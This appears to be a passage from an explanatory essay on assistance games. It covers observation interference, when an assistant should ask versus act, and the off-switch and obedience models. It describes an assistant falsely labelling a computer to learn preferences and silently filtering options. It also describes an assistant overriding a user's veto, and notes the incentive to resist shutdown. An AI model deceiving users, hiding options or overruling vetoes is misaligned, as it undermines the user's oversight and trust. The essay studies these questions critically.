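*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Scott Emmons, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, examines this case. An action by the assistant is *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff, but would give the user strictly more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred one because anyone can blur it, and the blurring can't be reliably undone.

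In their first example, an assistant installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips, on a remote machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which has a payoff of 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing for a payoff of 0. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected payoff of −0.5, so the user does nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has worked. This raises the expected payoff to 0.5, so the best assistant turns logging on even though the log will show its failures.

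Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant has no private information, there is always an optimal policy pair in which it does not interfere with the user's observations. The proof resembles the argument that the user can ignore extra information. If the assistant replaces a blurred observation with a sharp one, the user can mentally blur it and act as before.

The result changes when the assistant has private information. In the second example, the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Ten versions exist, but only some are available, and only some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. The user sees which versions are available, and the assistant sees which are compatible. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The payoff is 1 if the user installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

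The best assistant removes every incompatible version from the list. If only one of four versions is compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, while a user with the shortened list always succeeds. Every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference, and the user needs no special code to benefit from it, since any version left on the list will work.

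If the assistant can communicate freely with the user, it doesn't need to hide anything. It can show the full list and say which versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that with such a channel there is always an optimal policy pair without interference, but they still expect interference to matter in practice. Their theorem assumes that messages take no time or effort and that the user understands them, whereas real users need time to read and sometimes misunderstand.

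### What the user must know about the filter

The definition of interference applies to each action separately, as if the user didn't know why some versions were missing. But a user who knows the rule "remove whatever is incompatible" can infer that every version left on the list will work. The full list doesn't contain that information, so nobody could produce the shortened list from the full list alone. The filter therefore isn't interference when the definition is applied to the whole policy.

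Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair without interference in this second sense. Their proof starts with the optimal assistant policy that leaves the user least uncertain about the state. If another policy had the same effects and gave the user strictly more information, the user could ignore the extra information and do equally well. That policy would then also be optimal and would leave the user less uncertain, which contradicts the choice of the first policy. The old theorem about free information therefore still holds, but only for users who know the assistant's policy.

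Interference need not deceive a user who knows the assistant's policy, or who has accurate probabilities for the policies it might follow. That user can form beliefs from a filtered display that are not systematically wrong, though they may be less certain.

A variation on the folder example shows how much this knowledge can matter. Suppose a user wants to free disk space without permanently losing the files. Deleting the folder has a payoff of 10 if there is a backup and −20 if there isn't. Archiving it has a payoff of 4, because the files still take up space. A backup exists with probability 0.5. When the assistant checks for a backup, it warns the user if there is none and otherwise stays silent.

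| How often the assistant checks | How often the user thinks it checks | User's response to silence | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | Delete | 7 |
| Always | Never | Archive | 4 |
| Half the time | Half the time | Archive | 4 |
| Half the time | Always | Delete | 1 |

If the assistant checks half the time, the probability that a backup exists when it stays silent is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3. Deleting then has an expected payoff of 0, so the user should archive. A user who trusts the silence does worse than one who thinks the assistant never checks. Relying on silence is worthwhile only if the assistant checks at least three-quarters of the time.

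An assistant that also reports the backups it finds would earn 7 if it always checked and 5.5 if it checked half the time, minus a penalty for the time the user spends reading a short message. Those figures don't depend on what the user assumes silence means. This is a good reason for an assistant to report what it has checked when a mistake would be serious.

### Hiding facts to learn what the user wants

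Interference can also help an assistant learn the user's intent. In another example, a user picks one of two computers in a cluster. The user cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the make of processor. When both computers have ordinary processors, the user's choice doesn't reveal the stronger preference. The assistant could learn it by falsely labeling one of them as a graphics machine and seeing which one the user picks.

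A good choice now is worth 1, and a good choice by the assistant later is worth 10. If every combination of preferences is equally likely, honest labels have an expected payoff of 1 + 5 = 6 when both computers have ordinary processors. With the false label, the user gets the preferred make only half the time, but the assistant learns what to choose later, so the expected payoff rises to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Using the false label is interference even when the assistant's policy is judged as a whole.

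The assistant doesn't need to give the user false information if the two can talk in both directions. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before each of many decisions would be cumbersome. But one question would raise the payoff to 11, minus the burden of answering. The case for giving false information is therefore weak, since it is better only if that burden exceeds 0.5.

### Users who slip on close choices

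The remaining reason for interference requires no private information on either side. Suppose a user running a command must choose between two options, or flags. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives both flags' values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. After reading the summary, the user values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

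The user is noisily rational, with β = 1. The Boltzmann model gives the following results:

| What the user reads | Chance of choosing the better flag | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Full page, better flag worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full page, better flag worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full page, average | 86.5% | 3.86 |

The full page leads to slightly better choices when the stakes are high and considerably worse ones when they are low. Overall, the summary does better by about 0.07. Good's theorem doesn't apply, because it requires a decision-maker who always takes the best action after learning the facts.

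The model assumes that the user takes in the full page perfectly and then errs because the options are close, so the summary's advantage doesn't come from being easier to read. One strange consequence is that the full page is better for more careless users (β below about 0.77), by as much as 0.34. Above that threshold, the summary is better, but never by more than about 0.09. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that extra information can't hurt a user whose β is close enough to zero.

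The example is a poor argument for hiding detail from real people. Someone who has just read that one flag is slightly better would probably choose it, not pick the other flag a quarter of the time. Summaries save reading time and may prevent misreading, but a model would need to include those benefits.

### How much to hide

An assistant can convey what it knows about an option by hiding it, but then the user's own knowledge of that option goes unused. Emmons and colleagues simulated this trade-off with a choice among five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The user sees only the first quality. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products from the user, who then chooses noisily among those still visible. The best products to hide are those with the lowest second quality, counting it as 0.5 when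 the assistant can't see it.

Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the assistant could see two of the second qualities and the user chose almost at random, hiding four products was best, which amounts to making the choice for the user. With more careful users, hiding a moderate number did better. When the assistant could see none of these qualities, each product it hid lowered the payoff. Hiding helped more as the assistant saw more of them.

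The averages for the extreme cases follow from the rules without a simulation:

| Products hidden | Random user, assistant sees all five | Perfect user, assistant sees all five | Perfect user, assistant sees none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If a perfect user and a fully informed assistant could tell each other everything, they would average about 1.48. The best filter therefore provides a little over half the gain of open communication.

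The list of CUDA versions makes filtering look better than it usually is, because that user only wants a version that works with their current software. Another user might need a particular version and be willing to change everything else to get it. If a filter silently removed that version, the user would think it was unavailable. Filtering helps when hardly any users would want the hidden options, or when users can easily find out what is missing. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose interference and let users override it. A line such as "six incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would do both and take about a second to read.

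### Do people understand what an alert leaves out?

An assistant can also save the user's time by leaving out what the user already knows. This works only if people correctly infer what was left out, which an earlier experiment gave reason to doubt. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) describes the experiment, in which people drew fewer inferences from an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person.

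Das and colleagues tested this with 114 people recruited online. Participants watched 24 changing numbers that described four drones and had to click any number that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds and contained three or four problems. Before each scene, participants received a briefing on roughly 75 or 30 per cent of the problems to come. Everyone completed 20 scenes, ten with each kind of briefing.

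A spoken assistant helped the participants, but it didn't have time to announce every problem in full. For 56 of them, it described problems completely and in order ("drone 3, battery low") until it ran out of time. For the other 58, a planning program chose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail, based on what the briefing had covered. It might just say "battery low" to someone who already expected trouble with drone 3.

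| Result | Planner | Full alerts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems detected after a sparse briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems detected after a detailed briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Unbriefed problems announced | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Scenes in which participants found the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

The difference after a detailed briefing was not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern, with well-briefed people gaining most from the planner. The planner seems to have done better mainly because it spent its time on problems participants didn't expect. The two assistants differed in selection, timing and wording, so the experiment can't show how much the planner's shorter wording contributed.

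Participants understood the incomplete alerts. They had clicked a correct number by the end of the scene after 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 97.9 per cent of the planner's complete alerts. They took 0.62 seconds longer to click correctly after an incomplete alert ended, but those alerts were over a second shorter, so the correct click came about half a second sooner.

Participants' first click after an incomplete alert was correct 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 29 per cent it would have been if they had relied on the words alone. This comparison overstates what the briefing contributed, because someone who heard "battery low" could also check the four battery readings. But even after allowing for the displayed values, participants were more likely to click first on a number they had expected to become critical.

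Nobody told participants the planner's policy, but they knew that they and the assistant had received the same briefing, which gave them a basis for working out what a short alert meant. The planner also had accurate information about what they had been told, which an ordinary assistant would have to guess from a user's behaviour. Das and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of that guess in a later study. Until then, the results support brief alerts only where the user and assistant have demonstrably seen the same information. They don't support brief alerts for a user who must later explain events or hand over the job, because the planner's users detected more problems but were no more accurate afterwards about which values had become critical.

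## When to act and when to ask

An assistant that acts on a guess about the user's intent will sometimes be wrong, and one that always asks will waste the user's time with unnecessary questions. Which is better depends on the payoffs, and the calculation for a single decision takes only a few lines.

### How sure the assistant should be

In the folder example, the assistant can make two mistakes. It can wrongly act, by deleting files the user wanted to keep, or wrongly hold back, by archiving files the user wanted deleted. Let L_act and L_hold be what each mistake loses compared with the right action. If p is the assistant's belief in "delete", deleting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_act, and archiving has an expected loss of p × L_hold. Deleting is better when its expected loss is smaller, which means:

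p > L_act ÷ (L_act + L_hold)

Wrongly archiving loses 6 points here, while wrongly deleting loses 6 with a backup and 30 without one. So the assistant should delete when its probability that the user wants deletion is above 0.5 (6 ÷ 12) with a backup, or above 5/6 (30 ÷ 36) without one. A probability of 0.7 is therefore high enough only if there is a backup.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If wrongly acting is five times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 5/6, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. This helps designers because they can often judge roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other, even though they may have no idea how many points a lost file is worth.

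### What an answer is worth

Now suppose the assistant can ask "Do you want these files deleted for good?" and the answer reveals the intent. Reading and answering the question lowers the shared payoff by c, but the assistant then always takes the right action, so the payoff is 10 − c. Asking is worthwhile if 10 − c is more than the expected payoff of the assistant's best guess.

| | With a backup | Without a backup |
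|---|---|---|
| Best action without asking | Delete | Archive |
| Expected payoff of that action | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Ask if c is below | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Beliefs at which to ask if c is 2 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 14/15 |

The last row comes from comparing c with the expected loss of each action. Asking beats archiving when p × L_hold is more than c, and beats deleting when (1 − p) × L_act is more than c. With c at 2 and a belief of 0.7, the assistant should delete without asking if it sees a backup and ask if it doesn't. This policy has an average payoff of 8.1, compared with 8 for always asking and 7 for never asking.

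Real answers are less reliable than this. If one user in ten misreads the question and gives the wrong answer, the maximum value of asking falls from 1.8 to 1.2 points with a backup, and from 4.2 to about 2.9 without one. But an answer may apply to more than one request. If the user always wants the same thing done with old folders, and there is always a backup, an answer that covers ten folders is worth 18 points rather than 1.8. Remembering answers can therefore make more questions worth asking.

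### Letting the user correct a mistake

An assistant can also learn the user's intent by acting and seeing whether the user objects. This works only if the action can be undone, because the user corrects it afterward instead of vetoing it beforehand.

In the payoff table, restoring files from the backup loses 6 points. Suppose the designer adds an undo button that reduces this loss to 1 point. Deleting the files straight away now has an expected payoff of 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 9.7, because only the 30 per cent of users who wanted to keep their files need the button. Asking first is better only if the question loses less than 0.3 points, since it takes up every user's time, including that of users whose intent the assistant would have got right.

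Without a backup, nobody can undo a deletion, but the assistant can archive the files first and let the user request deletion. If making that request takes 1 point off the payoff, the expected payoff is 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 9.3. This assumes that users notice what the assistant did. If half of those who wanted the files deleted never notice the archive, the expected payoff falls to 7.55, and asking the user first would be better if the question lowered the payoff by less than 2.45 points. An undo feature is therefore a good substitute for questions only if the assistant also shows users what it has done.

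### Horvitz's rule

The threshold rule for interfaces goes back to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to a program called LookOut. LookOut read the email a user had just opened, estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Its first estimates came from a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from the user's actions.

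Horvitz assigns a value to each of four outcomes, since the program may act or not and the user may want the action or not. Setting the expected value of acting equal to that of not acting gives the threshold derived above. Asking adds two more values, one for a user who wants the action and one for a user who doesn't. A question is usually better than an unwanted action and worse than a wanted one, so there are two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, acted above the upper one, and asked in between. In the folder example with a backup and a penalty of 2 for asking, the thresholds are the 1/3 and 2/3 in the table.

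The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A failure to help is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers the threshold. LookOut's users could set the values of these outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. The program could also do less when it was uncertain. For example, if it couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar to the right week instead of choosing a day.

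Horvitz's calculation covers only one step. It compares the immediate expected values of acting, asking and waiting, and somebody has to supply the value of asking. That value has to account for everything that follows the answer, including what the assistant will do with it and whether it will need to ask a second question. This is a reasonable shortcut when there is only one possible action and one obvious question, as in LookOut. An assistant that can ask anything in plain English also has to work out which question is worth asking.

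### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

A common approach is to ask the question expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty the most. Researchers measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. They call the expected fall in entropy the *expected information gain*. The assistant may keep asking until the entropy falls below a set limit.

Maximizing information gain can lead an assistant to ask the wrong question. In the folder example, the assistant's uncertainty about whether to delete or keep the files has an entropy of 0.88 bits. Suppose the files are equally likely to be for work or for a hobby, and this makes no difference to what the user wants done with them. Asking which they are for would yield a full bit, so the assistant would ask that first, even though the answer has no value because it can't change the best action. Information gain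 also doesn't depend on the stakes. The question about deletion yields 0.88 bits with or without a backup, although the answer is worth 1.8 points in one case and 4.2 in the other.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal if the payoff is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant assigns to the true intent, there is no penalty for asking questions, and acting provides no information. Reducing uncertainty is therefore the right aim for an assistant whose only job is to know what the user wants.

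Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested the difference with a guessing game in which a language model had to identify either an animal, for a payoff of 1, or a patient's disease, for a payoff of 10. A rule that stops asking at a fixed level of confidence treats both versions alike. Their method estimates how much each possible answer would improve the final decision, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks only if the result is positive. They compared it with several simpler rules, including confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions, using the best setting of each rule for each task and penalty.

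Across four kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best of these rules in 18 of 20 conditions. Both exceptions came when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the guessing game. The method scored 5.01 against 3.65 when the penalty per question was 0.05, but 1.38 against 2.28 when the penalty was 0.10. At a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 for never asking. With accurate beliefs, the method couldn't do worse on average than never asking, because an assistant that correctly calculates the value of a question can always decide not to ask. The language model must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' stated probabilities were less accurate for diseases, the higher-stakes version, than for animals.

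### REVOIR

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their own method REVOIR, for "rational enquiry via value-of-information reasoning". It adds the possibility of correction. At each turn the assistant compares two values:

value of asking = expected payoff of acting after the answer − burden of the question and answer

value of acting = expected payoff of acting now + expected payoff of trying again after a correction − burden of the correction

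If the assistant's first action is final, the value of acting is just the expected payoff of acting now. The assistant asks only if the value of asking is higher.

A language model supplies every estimate. In the first of two tests, it proposes and weights five possible intents, then writes five candidate questions. For each question, it plays a user with each of the five intents, writes the answer that user would give, and revises the weights. It then drafts a response based on the new weights and scores that response against the possible intents. The assistant compares the highest-value question with acting at once.

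This first test, CondAmbigQA, consists of factual questions with several correct answers. One asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the answer depends on whether the user means the 1947 film or a remake. A second language model played the user and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the last two columns, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it.

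| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| Maximize information gain | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| Ask until certain enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Know the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

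ReAct is a standard way of prompting a model to alternate between reasoning and acting, without explicitly calculating value. It scored slightly higher than REVOIR here but needed about twice as many questions and corrections. The version of REVOIR in the table had the tightest limit on message length. With looser limits, it asked more questions and scored 0.553 when the first answer was final. REVOIR's clearest benefit is that it adapted to corrections. When the user could correct it, its average number of questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, while the averages for the other methods rose.

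The test is weaker evidence of how well REVOIR weighs interruptions. In the results above, an assistant's message counted as a burden only beyond 100 words, and a user's only beyond 50, so a short question counted as no burden, however inconvenient it might be.

In the second test, called ADAPT, a simulated household robot makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of these preferences that the finished breakfast satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could also ask questions while cooking.

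| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 0 |
| Policy fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Know the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

In this part of the test, the examples were the simulated people's own preferences, and the fine-tuned policy had trained on the same people. With new people, REVOIR satisfied 56.0 per cent of preferences and the fine-tuned policy 42.9 per cent. In both cases, REVOIR asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy.

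Much of this gain came from how the assistant represented its beliefs. The best version kept a separate probability for each preference, such as butter rather than oil. Another version used the same rule for deciding when to ask, but assigned probabilities to complete lists of preferences. Without examples, the first version satisfied 51.5 per cent of preferences and the second only 35.0 per cent, about the same as ReAct.

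### More reasoning, fewer questions

More time to think may not help a capable model work out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by running ReAct on CondAmbigQA with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. At every level above "low", the model asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not steadily improve. Other models showed a similar trend. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning mostly to improve their answer to one reading of the question, and little of it to check whether that reading was right. These were small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

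When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used more reasoning and answered without asking a question, it often covered several readings of the request, for instance by listing the actors in four versions of the film. It scored higher this way than every method that asked questions, though the scoring did not penalize length. Users would often want this for factual questions, since reading three extra lines is quicker than answering a clarifying question. Covering several readings doesn't help when the possible actions exclude each other, because an assistant can't both delete a folder and keep it.

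All of REVOIR's results come from simulated users. To check the simulation, nine people from a university read logged conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations. But of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected, people rejected only 8, so real users might make fewer corrections. REVOIR still performed fairly well when the simulated user brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." Neither test shows how real people would react to REVOIR's questions.

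Some evidence from real users supports the general approach. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed some details from detailed image descriptions and trained a language model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of missing details that the model included in its final description. Some of the simulated users lost patience, so the model had to ask the most useful questions early. In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the trained and untrained models to recreate reference images over 456 sessions. With the trained model, they matched the images better, answered fewer questions and took less time. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the participants had reference images and could therefore answer almost any question about them. Users with only a vague idea of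 what they want may find such questions harder.

### Guessing favours common tastes

An assistant that maximizes the average payoff can still serve some users badly every time. In the folder example with a backup, asking isn't worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by 2, so the assistant deletes the files. Every user who wanted them deleted gets 10, and every user who wanted to keep them gets 4.

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) model this problem by giving each user n yes-or-no preferences. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and each preference differs from the group's usual one with probability p. The assistant knows these probabilities but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest. The payoff is n − k − B, where B is the number of wrong guesses, so each question lowers the payoff by as much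 as a wrong guess does.

Suppose there are ten preferences, nine users in ten belong to the majority, and p is 0.1. An assistant that assumes majority tastes without asking gets an average of 8.2 preferences right. Even if one answer revealed the user's group with certainty, the assistant would guess each of the other nine preferences correctly only 90 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 8.1. It should therefore ask nothing, which means it gets an average of 9 preferences right for majority users and 1 for minority users. If the groups were the same size, one question would raise the average payoff from 5 to about 7.4, so the minority does badly because it is small, even though its tastes are just as predictable.

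A designer who cares about this can give more weight to users with low payoffs. Park and colleagues do so with a parameter γ, which is 0 when only the average matters and grows as the designer becomes more averse to inequality. They tested the method on data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked. When the penalty for each question was 0.3 times the reward for a correct guess, the best number of questions was four for γ = 0, nine for γ = 5 and all ten for γ = 10.

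As concern for the worst-off users (γ) increases, the best number of questions can rise and then fall back to zero. This happens in the original model, where each question subtracts as much from the payoff as a correct guess adds. However many questions the assistant asks, some users will have every remaining preference guessed wrong and end up with nothing, so at very high γ there is no reason to ask. The sushi result therefore depends on each question subtracting little from the payoff. The model also assumes that answering is equally burdensome for everyone and, except with the sushi data, that the assistant knows exactly how tastes are distributed. If an assistant underestimates how many people have unusual tastes, it will ask too few questions even to maximize the average payoff.

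### Looking past the next question

Looking only one step ahead can go wrong in the same model. With the proportions above but 40 preferences, the average payoff is 32.8 with no questions, about 32.0 with one and about 33.3 with two. One unusual answer leaves the assistant undecided between the groups, so it can't improve its guesses, but two unusual answers make it 90 per cent sure that the user belongs to the minority. An assistant that considers only the next question's immediate benefit would never ask the first one. M R and colleagues likewise point out that a question may be useful mainly because its answer makes a later question useful. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR has this limitation too.

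Telling an assistant to ask more questions is a crude remedy. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) finds that agents that turn ordinary requests into database queries often stop asking while important details are still unclear. Making them continue improved their queries considerably. But when they had to ask ten questions, an average of only 4.8 concerned a real ambiguity in the request, while 2.9 concerned unimportant details and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

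Timing also matters, because a long task gives the assistant many chances to ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it at different points while an agent was working. They reason that an answer is worth at most its original value multiplied by the share of work that doesn't yet depend on the missing information. On one set of tasks where the goal was missing, the proportion with at least one success in three attempts was 0.40 when the agent never received the goal, 0.78 when it arrived a tenth of the way through, and 0.44 when it arrived halfway through. Information about which data to use kept some of its value until about halfway, perhaps because agents could find part of it by exploring. Some of these figures rest on only a handful of tasks, but the drop for goals is large.

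When the agents could choose whether and when to ask, they asked about goals too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues tested models that their makers have since replaced, but the lesson for designers doesn't depend on the model. An agent should establish the user's goal before it starts work, and can often leave questions about details until they come up.

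The assistant may also be able to find the answer without the user. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask*, model several agents that share one busy person. At each step, an agent can search old records for a missing detail, do work that doesn't depend on it, or send the person a question. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, so at some point it is better to ask. If there is an even chance that the detail is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the chance of success is 25 per cent for the first search, 17 per cent for the second and 10 per cent for the third.

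An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask *earlier*, because the person can answer while the agent carries on. Wang and colleagues also prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately can always find the best order, because that order depends on everything else waiting for the same person. Their own method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay the other. In simulations, it reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules for when to ask. It assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed. Even so, the result means that a designer can't fix the cost of a question in advance for someone who runs several agents at once, because the same question may hold up more tasks when that person is busy.

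## When to leave the decision to the user

An assistant that asks a question still makes the decision itself once it has the answer. It can also defer, which means proposing an action and letting the user allow or veto it. The best-known model of deference grew out of the concern that a program pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when an assistant that shares its user's payoff has a reason to leave its off switch enabled.

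### The off-switch game

The assistant is considering one action, which has a payoff of U for both players. The user knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving the user a chance to object, for a payoff of U.
- It can stop, for a payoff of 0.
- It can defer. The payoff is then U if the user allows the action and 0 if the user vetoes it.

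In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress that the model applies whenever an assistant could hand a decision to a person, so it covers asking for confirmation as well as a literal off switch.

A rational user allows the action if U is positive and vetoes it if U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting always yields U and stopping always yields 0, so neither can do better than deferring, whatever U turns out to be. The same must hold on average:

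E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. The argument resembles Good's theorem about free evidence, with the user's decision as the evidence.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and stopping has a payoff of 0. Deferring to a user who always judges correctly has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 4 more than acting because the user vetoes the bad actions.

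Deferring helps only because the user's veto depends on U. If the user allowed the action with a fixed probability q regardless of U, deferring would yield 2q, which is never more than acting yields. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a user to lightning, which can also switch a machine off but carries no information about whether the machine was doing the right thing.

### Users who make mistakes

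Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The expected payoff of deferring becomes:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Acting yields 2 points, so deferring is better only if e is below 0.4. If the action is good with probability p and the stakes stay the same, deferring yields 10(p − e) and acting yields 10(2p − 1). Deferring is then best only if e is smaller than both p and 1 − p, which means the user must be less likely to make a mistake than the assistant following its own best guess. An assistant that is 95 per cent sure the action is good should defer only to a user who errs less than 5 per cent of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to two probabilities, one for the assistant's belief about which option is better and one for the user's rationality.

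Real users may be better at approving good actions than at catching bad ones. Wängberg and colleagues allow for this, and for any belief about U, by writing the payoff of deferring as:

(probability that the action is good × chance that the user allows a good action × average gain) − (probability that it is bad × chance that the user allows a bad action × average loss)

In the example, this gives the following results:

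| User | Expected payoff of deferring |
|---|---|
| Always decides correctly | 6 |
| Allows all good actions and half of the bad ones | 4 |
| Allows half of the good actions and no bad ones | 3 |
| Allows everything | 2 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 |
| Vetoes everything | 0 |

Someone who clicks "allow" without reading adds nothing, because the result is the same as if the assistant had acted alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the user as noisily rational, meaning that the user errs mostly when little is at stake. Suppose an action is worth +10 or −10, and the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is worth +10. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 0.2, the user makes the wrong decision 12 per cent of the time, so deferring has an expected value of 4.8, compared with 2 for acting. If the action is worth only +1 or −1, with the same odds, the user is wrong 45 per cent of the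 time, and deferring has an expected value of 0.15, compared with 0.2 for acting. The assistant should therefore make the small decision itself and leave the large one to the user, provided the user understands it. As they point out, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

### Overruling an order

A veto has no effect unless the assistant obeys it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a game in which the user orders an action and the assistant updates its belief about the user's intent, then either obeys or chooses another action. They prove that the best assistant always obeys if and only if the user is rational. A rational user's order is the best action for every intent that could have led to it, so it is also best on average. If the user sometimes errs, the best assistant overrules some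 orders and gets better results on average than one that always obeys.

The threshold of 0.4 applies here too. Suppose the user vetoes the action in the example. If e is 0.3, the assistant's belief that the action is good falls from 0.6 to:

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.39

The assistant should then obey. If e is 0.45, the belief falls only to 0.55, and the assistant should go ahead despite the veto. Deferring is better than acting in exactly those cases where an assistant that could override a veto would accept it.

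The assistant also becomes less obedient as it sees more orders, because it learns what the user wants. Eventually it follows only the orders that are right. Milli and colleagues show that an assistant can eventually add more value for users who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are weaker evidence of their intent.

### Uncertainty and the burden of deciding

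An assistant that is certain of U has no incentive to defer if the user might make a mistake. If an action is certain to be worth 2, the assistant gets 2 by acting and 1.98 on average by deferring to a user who wrongly vetoes one good action in a hundred. If the user never makes mistakes, acting and deferring are worth the same.

For an assistant whose belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to defer, meaning the payoff of deferring minus that of the better alternative:

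σ² × (average rate at which the chance of approval rises with U) − |μ| × (probability that the user overrides the assistant's best guess)

The second part is what deferring would lose if overrides happened at random. The first part grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely the user's decisions follow the payoff. If μ is 2, the incentive is:

| Standard deviation of the belief | Perfect user | Noisily rational user, β = 1 |
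|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.04 |

The assistant expects the action to be worth 2 in both rows, but the same user is worth consulting in only one.

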